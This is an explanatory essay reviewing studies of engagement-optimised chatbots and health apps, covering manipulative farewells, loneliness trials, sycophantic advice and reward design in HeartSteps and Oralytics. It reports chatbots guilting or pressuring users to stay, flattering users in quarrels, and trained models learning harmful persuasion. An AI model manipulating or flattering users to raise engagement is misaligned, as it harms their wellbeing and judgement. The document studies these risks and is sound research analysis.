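None of these studies shows why chatbots produce such messages. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training causes them. Hiniker and colleagues expect that companies could design new patterns deliberately or create them by accident while optimising for revenue.

The farewell experiments make training on engagement a plausible source of manipulative farewells, since they show that such replies would earn more reward. But the differences between apps don't fit this explanation neatly. Chai has published more than its rivals about optimising for engagement, yet of the five apps that used manipulative farewells, it used them least often. Its reward models may favour better conversation over trying to keep users from leaving. Or they may have had little chance to affect the audit, because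 the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface that may not use the same models and selection steps as the app.

Imitation of human text is another plausible source of this behavior. Characters in novels beg their lovers to stay, and people in online role-play often write actions, such as grabbing someone's arm, between asterisks. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed a woman who had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for an essay. Claude added an acknowledgements section that thanked "my human romantic partner", and she took this as a confession of love and began a relationship with it. It is hard to see how a reward for engagement would teach a chatbot to do that, whereas authors often thank their partners in acknowledgements.

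*When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) shows that a little training can lead a language model to claim feelings. The researchers trained five small models on 90 questions about matters such as death and self-identity. They rewarded one version of each model for answering as if it had feelings and wanted to go on existing, and another version for the opposite. When asked whether it was anxious about its existence ending, the first version of one model wrote that it was, and the second wrote that it had no emotions. No users took part in the training, so a chatbot can learn to claim feelings without any reward for keeping people talking. The result also means that a company could probably train its chatbot to stop telling users it is suffering.

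A character's description also affects how it responds to a goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters that the apps displayed. If someone has written a character as a possessive boyfriend, the model is following instructions when it refuses to let the user go. Engagement might still play a part, because characters that hold people's attention become popular, and apps bring popular characters more users by displaying them. Possessive characters could spread this way without anyone training a model on engagement.

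There is also some evidence of deliberate design, though it comes from an app's interface rather than the chatbots' replies. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI displayed to people who were about to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". Somebody at the company presumably wrote or approved this message. It shows that the company was willing to use an emotional appeal to keep people, but not that it told its characters to do the same.

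De Freitas and his colleagues suggest that Flourish produced no manipulative farewells because its designers prioritized wellbeing over retention. That may be right, but Flourish could also differ from the other apps in its underlying model, instructions and characters. The audit establishes only that a companion app doesn't have to respond to goodbyes manipulatively.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could test an openly available model with the apps' character descriptions and the same farewells. If its replies pressed users to stay as often as the apps' replies do, engagement training would not be needed to explain the behaviour. They could also swap a jealous character for an easy-going one while using the same model. Deliberate design would be visible in a company's standing instructions to its models, and possibly in identical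 phrases from unrelated characters.

Companies are best placed to measure the effect of engagement training. The audit found that 13.5% of Chai's replies to goodbyes were manipulative. Suppose Chai's reward model picked each reply from 16 candidates, as it usually does. If it always ranked manipulative farewells highest, only 0.9% of the candidates would need to be manipulative to produce that rate, because $1 - 0.991^{16} \approx 0.135$. If it ranked them no differently from other replies, 13.5% of the candidates would be manipulative. Chai could find out which case is closer to the truth by counting manipulative farewells among the replies its reward model rejected.

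## What studies of chatbot users found over weeks and months

The farewell experiments measured a few extra minutes of conversation, which alone would be a minor harm. Researchers have also followed users for weeks or months to see whether they became lonelier or more dependent. Most trials that randomly assigned people to different chatbots found no average effect on loneliness or wellbeing. Surveys of people who chose to use chatbots often link heavier use to worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

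### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT ran one of the first large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a voice instructed to be emotionally distant, or a voice instructed to be more engaging. They also assigned topics that were personal (such as a treasured memory), practical (such as budgeting) or left open. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

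The revised report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Telling a chatbot to be engaging didn't measurably make people lonelier or more dependent. But five minutes a day is little exposure, and only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished the study. People who disliked the chatbot's effect on them may have been among those who left.

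An earlier analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), had found more favorable results for the voice modes. It reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But adjusting for time can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the version people get may affect how long they use it. If the engaging voice keeps people who would otherwise have stopped after five minutes, its heavy users are different kinds of people from the heavy users of text.

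Across all nine groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and spending less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused either change.

Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required 140 minutes, but a few used it for far longer. The clearest pattern was that the heaviest users became more dependent on it and socialised less. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the researchers did not assign usage at random, so these associations don't establish that extra use caused the changes.

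Phang and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or pet names in more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They focused on about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. Even among these, most rarely or never showed a given sign, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, though some users showed more of them. OpenAI had too little information about these users to tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the change.

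### Why heavy users can be lonelier even if chatbots help

Suppose that heavy users begin a study 0.5 standard deviations (SD) lonelier than light users, and that the chatbot makes them 0.1 SD less lonely. They are still 0.4 SD lonelier at the end, so a survey taken then would make a helpful chatbot look harmful. (These figures are invented.)

Measuring loneliness at the start of a study helps, but it doesn't account for what happens later. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to a chatbot every night, which could make the chatbot look harmful. A chatbot could also look helpful if people who are already getting better have the energy to try a new app.

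*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a period. The researchers balanced the groups for how heavily and how long people had used ChatGPT, and checked account records for anyone who broke the rules. Those who stopped became less lonely and interacted more with other people. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use can make people lonelier. However, the study covered everything people do with an assistant, so much of the effect could come from the time it takes up rather than from emotional manipulation.

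### A companion against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for ten minutes a day over 21 days.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was gone by the end of the study. The study, which 155 people completed, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a modest harm or benefit.

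Four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued playing, compared with 22% of the Replika users. Six of 65 people were still using Replika, while 26 of 65 were still playing. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are irresistible, especially since Replika answered nearly a third of goodbyes with a manipulative message in De Freitas's audit. But these people were assigned to use Replika and hadn't gone looking for a companion, so the result provides little evidence about people who do.

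People who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. But their scores on the separate social health scale did not change more than other people's, so they may have been wrong about the benefit. People who were lonelier or had poorer mental health did not report larger effects, although the Replika group included only 31 of them.

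Other studies have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several, including short-term research by De Freitas. The type of app may also matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial among students, found that positive emotions improved with Flourish, the wellness app that had produced no manipulative farewells.

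### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who already used the companion app Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys asked how much chatbots were part of people's daily lives, whether people used them for company, and how much they confided in them.

People who used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and also used it more for company and confided in it more. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start. Part of the link ran through time spent with other people in person. One SD more intensive use went with 0.17 SD less time with others, and one SD less time with others went with about 0.14 SD lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human contact:

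$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.024$$

A difference of 0.024 SD is tiny for any one person. The remaining direct association was larger, at −0.06 SD, but was not statistically significant.

The order of events is uncertain because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. The same equations would fit if someone saw fewer people after their friends moved away, felt worse and then turned to Character.AI. Sixty-three per cent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and the heaviest users were less likely than others to return. The researchers adjusted for this as far as their data allowed. I find the displacement explanation plausible, partly because the experiment in which people gave up AI assistants is consistent with it, but this survey alone can't establish it.

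### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the trial most relevant to what engagement training might do to people (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They made five versions of one language model, which differed in how strongly they tried to build a relationship with the user. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and took a personal interest in them, while the coldest was formal and avoided all of this.

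A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a list $v$ that stands for relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state $h$ as it wrote:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the model behaves normally. Positive values make it seek a relationship with the user, and negative values, down to −1, make it avoid one. The researchers could therefore adjust the strength of the behaviour, and users couldn't easily talk the model out of it.

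They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. Some people discussed personal and emotional matters and others discussed politics. A parallel trial gave 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial:

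| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, all conversations | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

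Over time, people liked the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The comparison needs some caution, because most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot and a little sadness would be normal.

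About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one more person did. The pattern is based on trends in participants' ratings over a month and is not a diagnosis of dependence.

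Conversations with the warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more, but this benefit shrank over the month. That may be why short studies find an emotional benefit and longer ones do not. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who had discussed politics. Comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that this gap arose because the political conversations helped, while the emotional ones had no effect, although people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

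An average effect of zero can hide serious harm to a few people. The trial's margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 SD in either direction. If the warm versions had lowered the emotional health of 5% of people by a full SD and not affected anyone else, the average would have fallen by 0.05 SD, which the trial could easily have missed. Emotional conversations are concentrated among a small share of ChatGPT's users, so any harm would probably fall mostly on them.

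The results also bear on the choice of reward. A company that collects ratings after a first conversation will find a large advantage for the warm versions. If it waits a month, most of the advantage has gone, and if both trends continued in a straight line, the rest would disappear after about 11 more conversations. So far this favours longer horizons. But people's intention to seek AI companionship was still higher with the warm versions after a month, so a company that optimised for retention might choose them anyway. (This assumes that people do what they say they intend to do.)

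Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around $\lambda = 0.5$, and fell at the highest level, perhaps because a chatbot that claims a whole life story is off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if $\lambda$ were 0.28, and that models had become steadily more relationship-seeking since 2023. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain this trend, but they did not test this.

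### What counts as depending on a chatbot

The results of these studies are hard to compare, partly because the studies measure dependence differently. Fang and colleagues used a questionnaire, Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness, and Guingrich and Graziano checked who was still using the app. A person can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, someone who plays Wordle every morning has a habit, but probably wouldn't grieve if it closed.

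Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, look for signs of overreliance in the conversations themselves. They count turning to an AI for comfort as reliance, which becomes *overreliance* when it grows compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgement. They list 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and record harm separately, so that the behaviours and the harm can be compared.

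The researchers applied the list of signs of overreliance to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. At least one sign appeared in 63% of conversations, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, or about 12 of them. Most people who showed a sign of overreliance therefore showed no harm in the transcript, though harms such as lost sleep or a neglected friend might never come up there.

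Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. A company could use such a detector to estimate harm that message counts don't measure.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also serve people badly without making them lonely. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) studied people who ask for advice about a quarrel. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where readers had blamed the poster.

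Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such advice does. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit's readers had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the sycophantic chatbot, on scales from 1 to 7. The two ratings of the chatbot come from the 2025 preprint of the same study:

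| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In a third experiment, telling some people that the reply came from a human made no significant difference to its effect on their views of the conflict. People also described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or objective about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many did not notice the sycophantic one was taking their side.

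The comparison is more extreme than the choice a company faces. In the live conversations, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. No group received balanced advice. Part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, and some of the preference for flattery may be dislike of being criticised. Nobody knows who was at fault in people's own conflicts. The sycophantic chatbot was realistic, though, because it endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

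The last two rows of the table matter most for training. Williams and colleagues had to instruct their simulated users to reward harmful replies, but here real people gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to repair a relationship. Ordinary participants showed this preference on average, so a model trained on such ratings could learn to side with every user, without needing to find a gullible 2%. Measuring return visits instead of ratings might not help either, since people also said they were more likely to come back.

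### The experiment that is still missing

No published study has randomly assigned people to chatbots trained with or without a reward for engagement and then measured their loneliness, dependence or wellbeing. Chai came closest with a 30-day test of its reward models, but it used them to select the chatbot's replies instead of to train the chatbot, and it didn't measure how users felt.

The academic trials measured how people felt, but the researchers chose the chatbot's behaviour, through instructions or a steering vector. Training with an engagement reward might produce a chatbot milder than the warmest version in the study by Kirk and colleagues, or one that uses tactics no researcher thought to include.

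A direct test would take one model, train two copies that differ only in the reward, and give them to randomly chosen users for several months. It would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 SD, it would need about

$$2 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}300$$

people in each group. That is a lot for a university, but Chai already shows each new model to around 5,000 users. The company would mainly have to add a wellbeing questionnaire, keep the groups apart for longer, and ask people's consent.

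## Health apps that learn when to prompt patients

Makers of health apps have a better reason than most companies to want engagement, because a treatment can't help someone who has stopped using it. Many people do stop. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give high dropout rates as a reason to avoid annoying users with too many messages. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that badly delivered prompts can lead people to delete an app.

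In *Supporting Adolescent Engagement with Artificial Intelligence–Driven Digital Health Behavior Change Interventions*, Giovanelli, Rowe and colleagues (2023) describe engagement as a key predictor of whether such programmes work. They borrow a distinction between "little e", engagement with the app, and "Big E", engagement in the healthy behaviour it promotes. A link between the two doesn't prove that app use improves health, because people determined to drink less may also open the app more often.

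HeartSteps, which encourages walking, and Oralytics, which encourages tooth brushing, are two of the best-documented apps that use reinforcement learning to time their prompts. University researchers built both and rewarded the algorithms for steps and brushing instead of app use.

### HeartSteps

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the algorithm in the app's second version, which they designed for a 90-day trial among people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm either sends a walking suggestion or stays silent. The state includes the user's location, the temperature, recent step counts, how much they use the app and how many suggestions they have had lately. The reward is

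$$R_t = \log(\text{steps in the next 30 minutes})$$

The logarithm makes a rise from 100 steps to 200 count as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

By itself, this reward would favour too many suggestions, because a suggestion tends to help straight away while the annoyance builds up later. In the first HeartSteps trial, which followed 37 sedentary adults for 42 days, suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. The second version therefore keeps a running total called *dosage*:

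$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Constant suggestions would push the dosage towards 20. Once they stopped, it would halve in just under three days.

Each night, the algorithm estimates $\eta(X)$, the future reward that it would lose by sending another suggestion at dosage $X$. It then sends a suggestion with probability

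$$P(\text{extra reward now} > \eta(X))$$

but never less than 0.1 or more than 0.8, so that it keeps learning and researchers can analyse the results afterwards. Suppose that it expects a suggestion to add 0.3 to the reward (about 35% more steps), with a standard deviation of 0.2. With no future cost, the formula gives 0.93, which the upper limit cuts to 0.8. If $\eta(X)$ is 0.4, the probability falls to 0.31. (These figures are invented.)

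The penalty mainly covers the near future. The discount factor that did best in simulation was 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of about ten decisions, or two days.

### Oralytics

Oralytics pairs a phone app with an electric toothbrush that records brushing. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a message before the user's usual brushing time. The state consists of the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent messages and whether they opened the app the day before. The reward is a brushing score minus a cost:

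$$R = Q - C, \qquad Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

$B$ is the number of seconds spent brushing and $P$ the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. The cap of 180 stops the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. If the app sends no message, $C$ is 0. If it sends one,

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar B > 111 \text{ and } \bar A > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A > 0.8]$$

Here $\bar B$ is the average brushing score over the past week and $\bar A$ is the share of opportunities at which the app sent a message. Both give recent days more weight. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers assumed that people who already brush well lose patience sooner.

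They planned to set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to 100. If someone has recently received messages at 60% of opportunities, there is no penalty for sending another if they brush poorly, and a 100-point penalty if they brush well. Above 80%, the penalty is 100 points for a poor brusher and 200 for a good one. Since the score can't exceed 180, no message could make up for a 200-point penalty.

HeartSteps estimates its penalty from data, whereas experts chose the thresholds for the penalty used by Trella and colleagues. With only 140 decisions per person, Trella and colleagues did not expect to have enough data to learn the delayed effects of prompts. They used an algorithm that optimizes almost entirely for immediate reward, with the penalty as a proxy for those delayed effects.

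They tested the penalty on simulated users who became less responsive after too many messages. In all three versions of the simulation, the algorithm without the penalty produced the worst brushing. But the simulated users lost interest at exactly the thresholds used in the penalty, so this result was close to inevitable. The simulation also drew on the brushing records of only 13 people, none of whom had received messages.

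### What the trials found

Liao and colleagues report early results for eight pilot users of HeartSteps. In the half hour after each decision time, these users averaged 288 steps during a first week without the app and 413 afterwards, and seven of the eight walked more. The results don't show how much the algorithm contributed, because the pilot had no control group and the app included other features, such as suggestions to get up after sitting for a while.

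The algorithm was slow to reduce suggestions for two of the pilot users. One did not respond to them, and the algorithm's estimate of the suggestions' benefit fell below zero, but it still sent them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. The other responded well at first and received many suggestions. When this person began to lose interest, the algorithm took about six days to start sending fewer.

In a simulation based on the first trial, the new algorithm earned more reward than a standard myopic one for 29 of 37 simulated users. However, the two algorithms also estimated the effect of a suggestion differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of counting dosage.

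The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 dental patients in Los Angeles, each of whom took part for 70 days. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the algorithm had learned a real effect of the messages. They repeatedly simulated the trial with messages that had no benefit in a given situation, and checked whether the real algorithm's estimates differed clearly from the simulated ones.

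In some situations, the algorithm had learned whether a message was worth sending. It favoured sending one in the evening to someone who had been averaging about 28 seconds of good brushing, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. A morning message was not worth sending to someone who already brushed well, had received more messages and had opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably chance. The paper leaves the main question, whether messages improved brushing overall, to a separate analysis.

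Many messages came too late to help. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that brushing came before the message in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a message and brushed. The app had scheduled messages by the brushing times that participants gave at the start, which often differed from their actual routines. A newer version learns each person's routine.

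A randomised trial of this newer system is under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants and runs from January 2026 to September 2027. Only one group receives the personalised coaching, and the main outcome is how well people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks. The trial tests the coaching as a whole, so a good result wouldn't show that RL had improved on a fixed schedule.

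### How the reward changes what the app learns

Suppose that a walking app can send one of two messages. The first says that the rain has stopped and suggests a ten-minute walk. The second says, "We've noticed a change in your heart health. Tap to see more." The user opens the app, finds an ordinary chart and stays on the sofa, slightly worried. All the figures are invented:

| | Walking suggestion | Worrying message |
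|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user opens the app | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Extra steps in the next half hour | 150 | 0 |
| Emotional suitability, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An algorithm rewarded for app openings would learn to send the worrying message, and one rewarded for steps would learn to send the walking suggestion. A reward based on heart disease would be closest to what the designers want, but the results would come years too late to teach the algorithm anything. The options compare roughly as follows:

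| Reward | Delay | Noise | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| App openings | Minutes | Low, since the app records each one | Easy: worry or curiosity is enough |
| Steps or brushing | Half an hour to a day | High: trackers count stray hand movements, and people skip brushing for many reasons | Harder: the behaviour, or at least the sensor reading, has to change |
| Clinical outcome, such as blood pressure or gum disease | Months or years | High for any one person, with few measurements | Hardest, but there is too little feedback to learn from |

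Gazi and colleagues describe the compromise of building the reward from several short-term measures that plausibly lead to the distant outcome. This works only to the extent that improving those measures improves the outcome. If people walk more after each suggestion but sit more for the rest of the day, their blood pressure may not improve.

Some health researchers reward engagement itself. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. In a 30-day trial with 122 participants, the researchers rewarded the algorithm when people engaged with the app and its prompts. The algorithm took reported cannabis use into account when choosing what to do, but it received no reward for reducing that use. It could therefore learn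 which prompts people responded to, but not which ones helped them. Rewarding lower reported use would have a different weakness, because it would also reward prompts that made people ashamed to report their use honestly.

Newer work on HeartSteps uses engagement more as a warning sign than as a goal. In a simulation in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the reward is the user's commitment to being active that day, while engagement reflects the harm done by prompting people and taking measurements. This could help an algorithm detect when it is tiring users, without rewarding it for every extra minute they spend in the app.

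### Adding emotions to the reward

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose putting engagement and emotional wellbeing into a single reward. They have in mind people with depression, addiction or serious mental illness, whom an app might harm by maximising engagement. Their state includes an estimate of the person's mood, drawn from signs such as their writing, tone of voice or own reports. The reward is

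$$R = w_{\text{eng}}\, r_{\text{eng}} + w_{\text{emo}}\, r_{\text{emo}} - w_{\text{safety}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{safety violation}]$$

where $r_{\text{eng}}$ measures engagement, $r_{\text{emo}}$ measures how well the action suits the person's emotional state, and the last term is a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

The choice of weights can bring the original problem back. Suppose app openings count as engagement and neither of the two messages above breaks a safety rule. If the other two weights are both 1, the walking suggestion scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 and the worrying message scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If a manager who wants more active users doubles the weight on engagement, the scores become 1.2 and 1.5, and the app learns to worry people again. An error in the emotional score can have the same effect. If the mood detector misclassifies worry as motivation and gives the worrying message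 0.5, that message scores 1.1, more than the walking suggestion, even with equal weights.

Keerthana and Gupta suggest comparing policies across many combinations of weights, or learning the weights. They also add a limit that doesn't depend on the weights. Each action has a score for emotional or ethical harm, and the expected total must stay below a threshold $d$. During training, a penalty on this harm score rises whenever the total is above the threshold.

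A limit on the average can still allow serious harm to a few people. Suppose the algorithm may send an average of one distressing message per user. It could meet this limit by sending 50 to each of 2% of users and none to anyone else. If distress increased engagement most among those 2%, this would also produce the most engagement possible within the limit. A separate limit for each person would prevent this.

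The framework is untested even in simulation. Keerthana and Gupta describe simulated users and ways of measuring success, but they report no results.

### Prewritten messages and generated ones

HeartSteps and Oralytics leave an algorithm little room to manipulate anyone's emotions. It can choose when to send a message, but not what the message says. It also has little data about any one person, so Oralytics learned a single policy from all participants' data. In a simulation based on the trial, learning a separate policy for each participant did slightly worse.

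The prewritten messages are meant to persuade. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) says that some Oralytics messages are about winning a gift for oneself or a favourite charity. BiotechHunter's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions* lists curiosity among the app's strategies, and curiosity also helped explain why people stayed when a companion chatbot had "one more thing" to say. But people wrote the Oralytics messages, and ethics boards approved the trials.

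Trella and colleagues report that staff also monitored the algorithms during the Oralytics and MiWaves trials. The staff checked for unreasonable numbers of prompts and for probabilities outside the allowed range, and found neither. These checks suit an algorithm that can only err by sending too many or too few prompts, but they wouldn't detect a cruel message.

Using a language model to write the messages would remove most of these limits. It could try thousands of phrasings, adapt them using information about each person and keep whatever received the most reward. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to do this, and vetoing harmful examples only partly prevented it. Trella and colleagues note that language models create new monitoring problems, partly because their output varies unpredictably.

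Giovanelli and colleagues see generating new content as one of AI's main roles in keeping adolescents engaged with health programmes, alongside measuring and predicting engagement. The current Oralytics trial is a small step towards this. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, RL adjusts the content of the coaching prompts as well as their timing and frequency. If the algorithm only picks from messages that staff have approved, the risk of emotional manipulation remains small.

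Rewarding the health behaviour instead of app openings would remove the incentive to send worrying messages that don't change behaviour, but not the incentive to send those that do. If a father walks further after being told that his children may grow up without him than after a remark about the weather, an algorithm rewarded for steps will learn to send him the first message. Some doctors might consider this justified and others cruel, but the step count doesn't measure his distress. An app would have to measure that separately, or clinicians would have to read the messages before the algorithm could use them.

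## Chatbots used for mental health support

HeartSteps and Oralytics choose when to send messages that people wrote in advance. A chatbot used for mental health support writes its own messages, and the conversation is the treatment. The choice of reward matters more here because good treatment is often unpleasant and ends if it works.

### Where treatment and engagement conflict

Therapists treat many anxiety problems with exposure, in which patients face what they fear in planned steps, without escaping, until the fear fades. At first this feels worse than avoiding it.

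Someone who is afraid of illness asks whether a headache could be a tumour, hears that it almost certainly isn't, and feels better until the doubt returns and they ask again. The relief teaches them to keep asking, and they never find out that the doubt would have faded by itself. A chatbot will keep answering long after a friend would have tired of the question. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical paper by Golden and Aboujaoude, who argue that general-purpose chatbots may reinforce reassurance-seeking and avoidance in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

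Even a patient's mood after a session can be a misleading measure of whether therapy is helping. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Turkle points out that therapists try to develop a person's capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, and don't necessarily aim to send patients away happier. A rating at the end of a conversation can't measure that capacity.

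### Reassurance, worked through

Suppose that a woman with health anxiety scores 12 on a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21, where higher is worse. A chatbot could follow either of two policies. The reassuring policy answers her question every time. The therapeutic policy answers it properly once, including when to see a doctor, and after that helps her put up with the doubt for a little longer each time before she checks. All the figures are invented:

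| | Reassuring: sessions per week | Reassuring: score at end | Therapeutic: sessions per week | Therapeutic: score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 13 |
| Weeks 5–8 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Weeks 9–12 | 11 | 13 | 1 | 5 |

Over 12 weeks, the user has 4 × (7 + 9 + 11) = 108 sessions with the reassuring policy and 36 with the therapeutic one. Training that rewards the number of sessions therefore selects the reassuring policy, even though it leaves her slightly worse than when she started.

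Counting rewards over a longer period strengthens the wrong choice, because a patient who recovers stops using the product. The reassuring policy leads by 28 sessions to 20 after four weeks, and after 12 weeks it has three times as many sessions as the other policy. In the goodbye example, by contrast, counting later rewards could correct the system if guilt drove people away.

Rewarding a fall in her symptoms would select the right policy, but only if the company waits. At week 4 the reassuring policy has improved her score by one point and the therapeutic one has worsened it by one. A company could also mix the two signals and pay $w$ for each point by which her score falls. The reassuring policy then earns $108 - w$ over 12 weeks and the therapeutic one $36 + 7w$, so the therapeutic policy wins when

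$$36 + 7w > 108 - w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 9$$

One point on the questionnaire would have to count for more than nine sessions.

The example assumes that she puts up with the therapeutic policy. If it is so strict that she deletes the app in the first week, she gets no treatment. A therapy chatbot needs enough engagement to deliver treatment, but engagement beyond that may be a bad sign.

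### Therabot

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can treat people comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 were randomly assigned to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day to talk to it, and for another four weeks they could use it without prompts.

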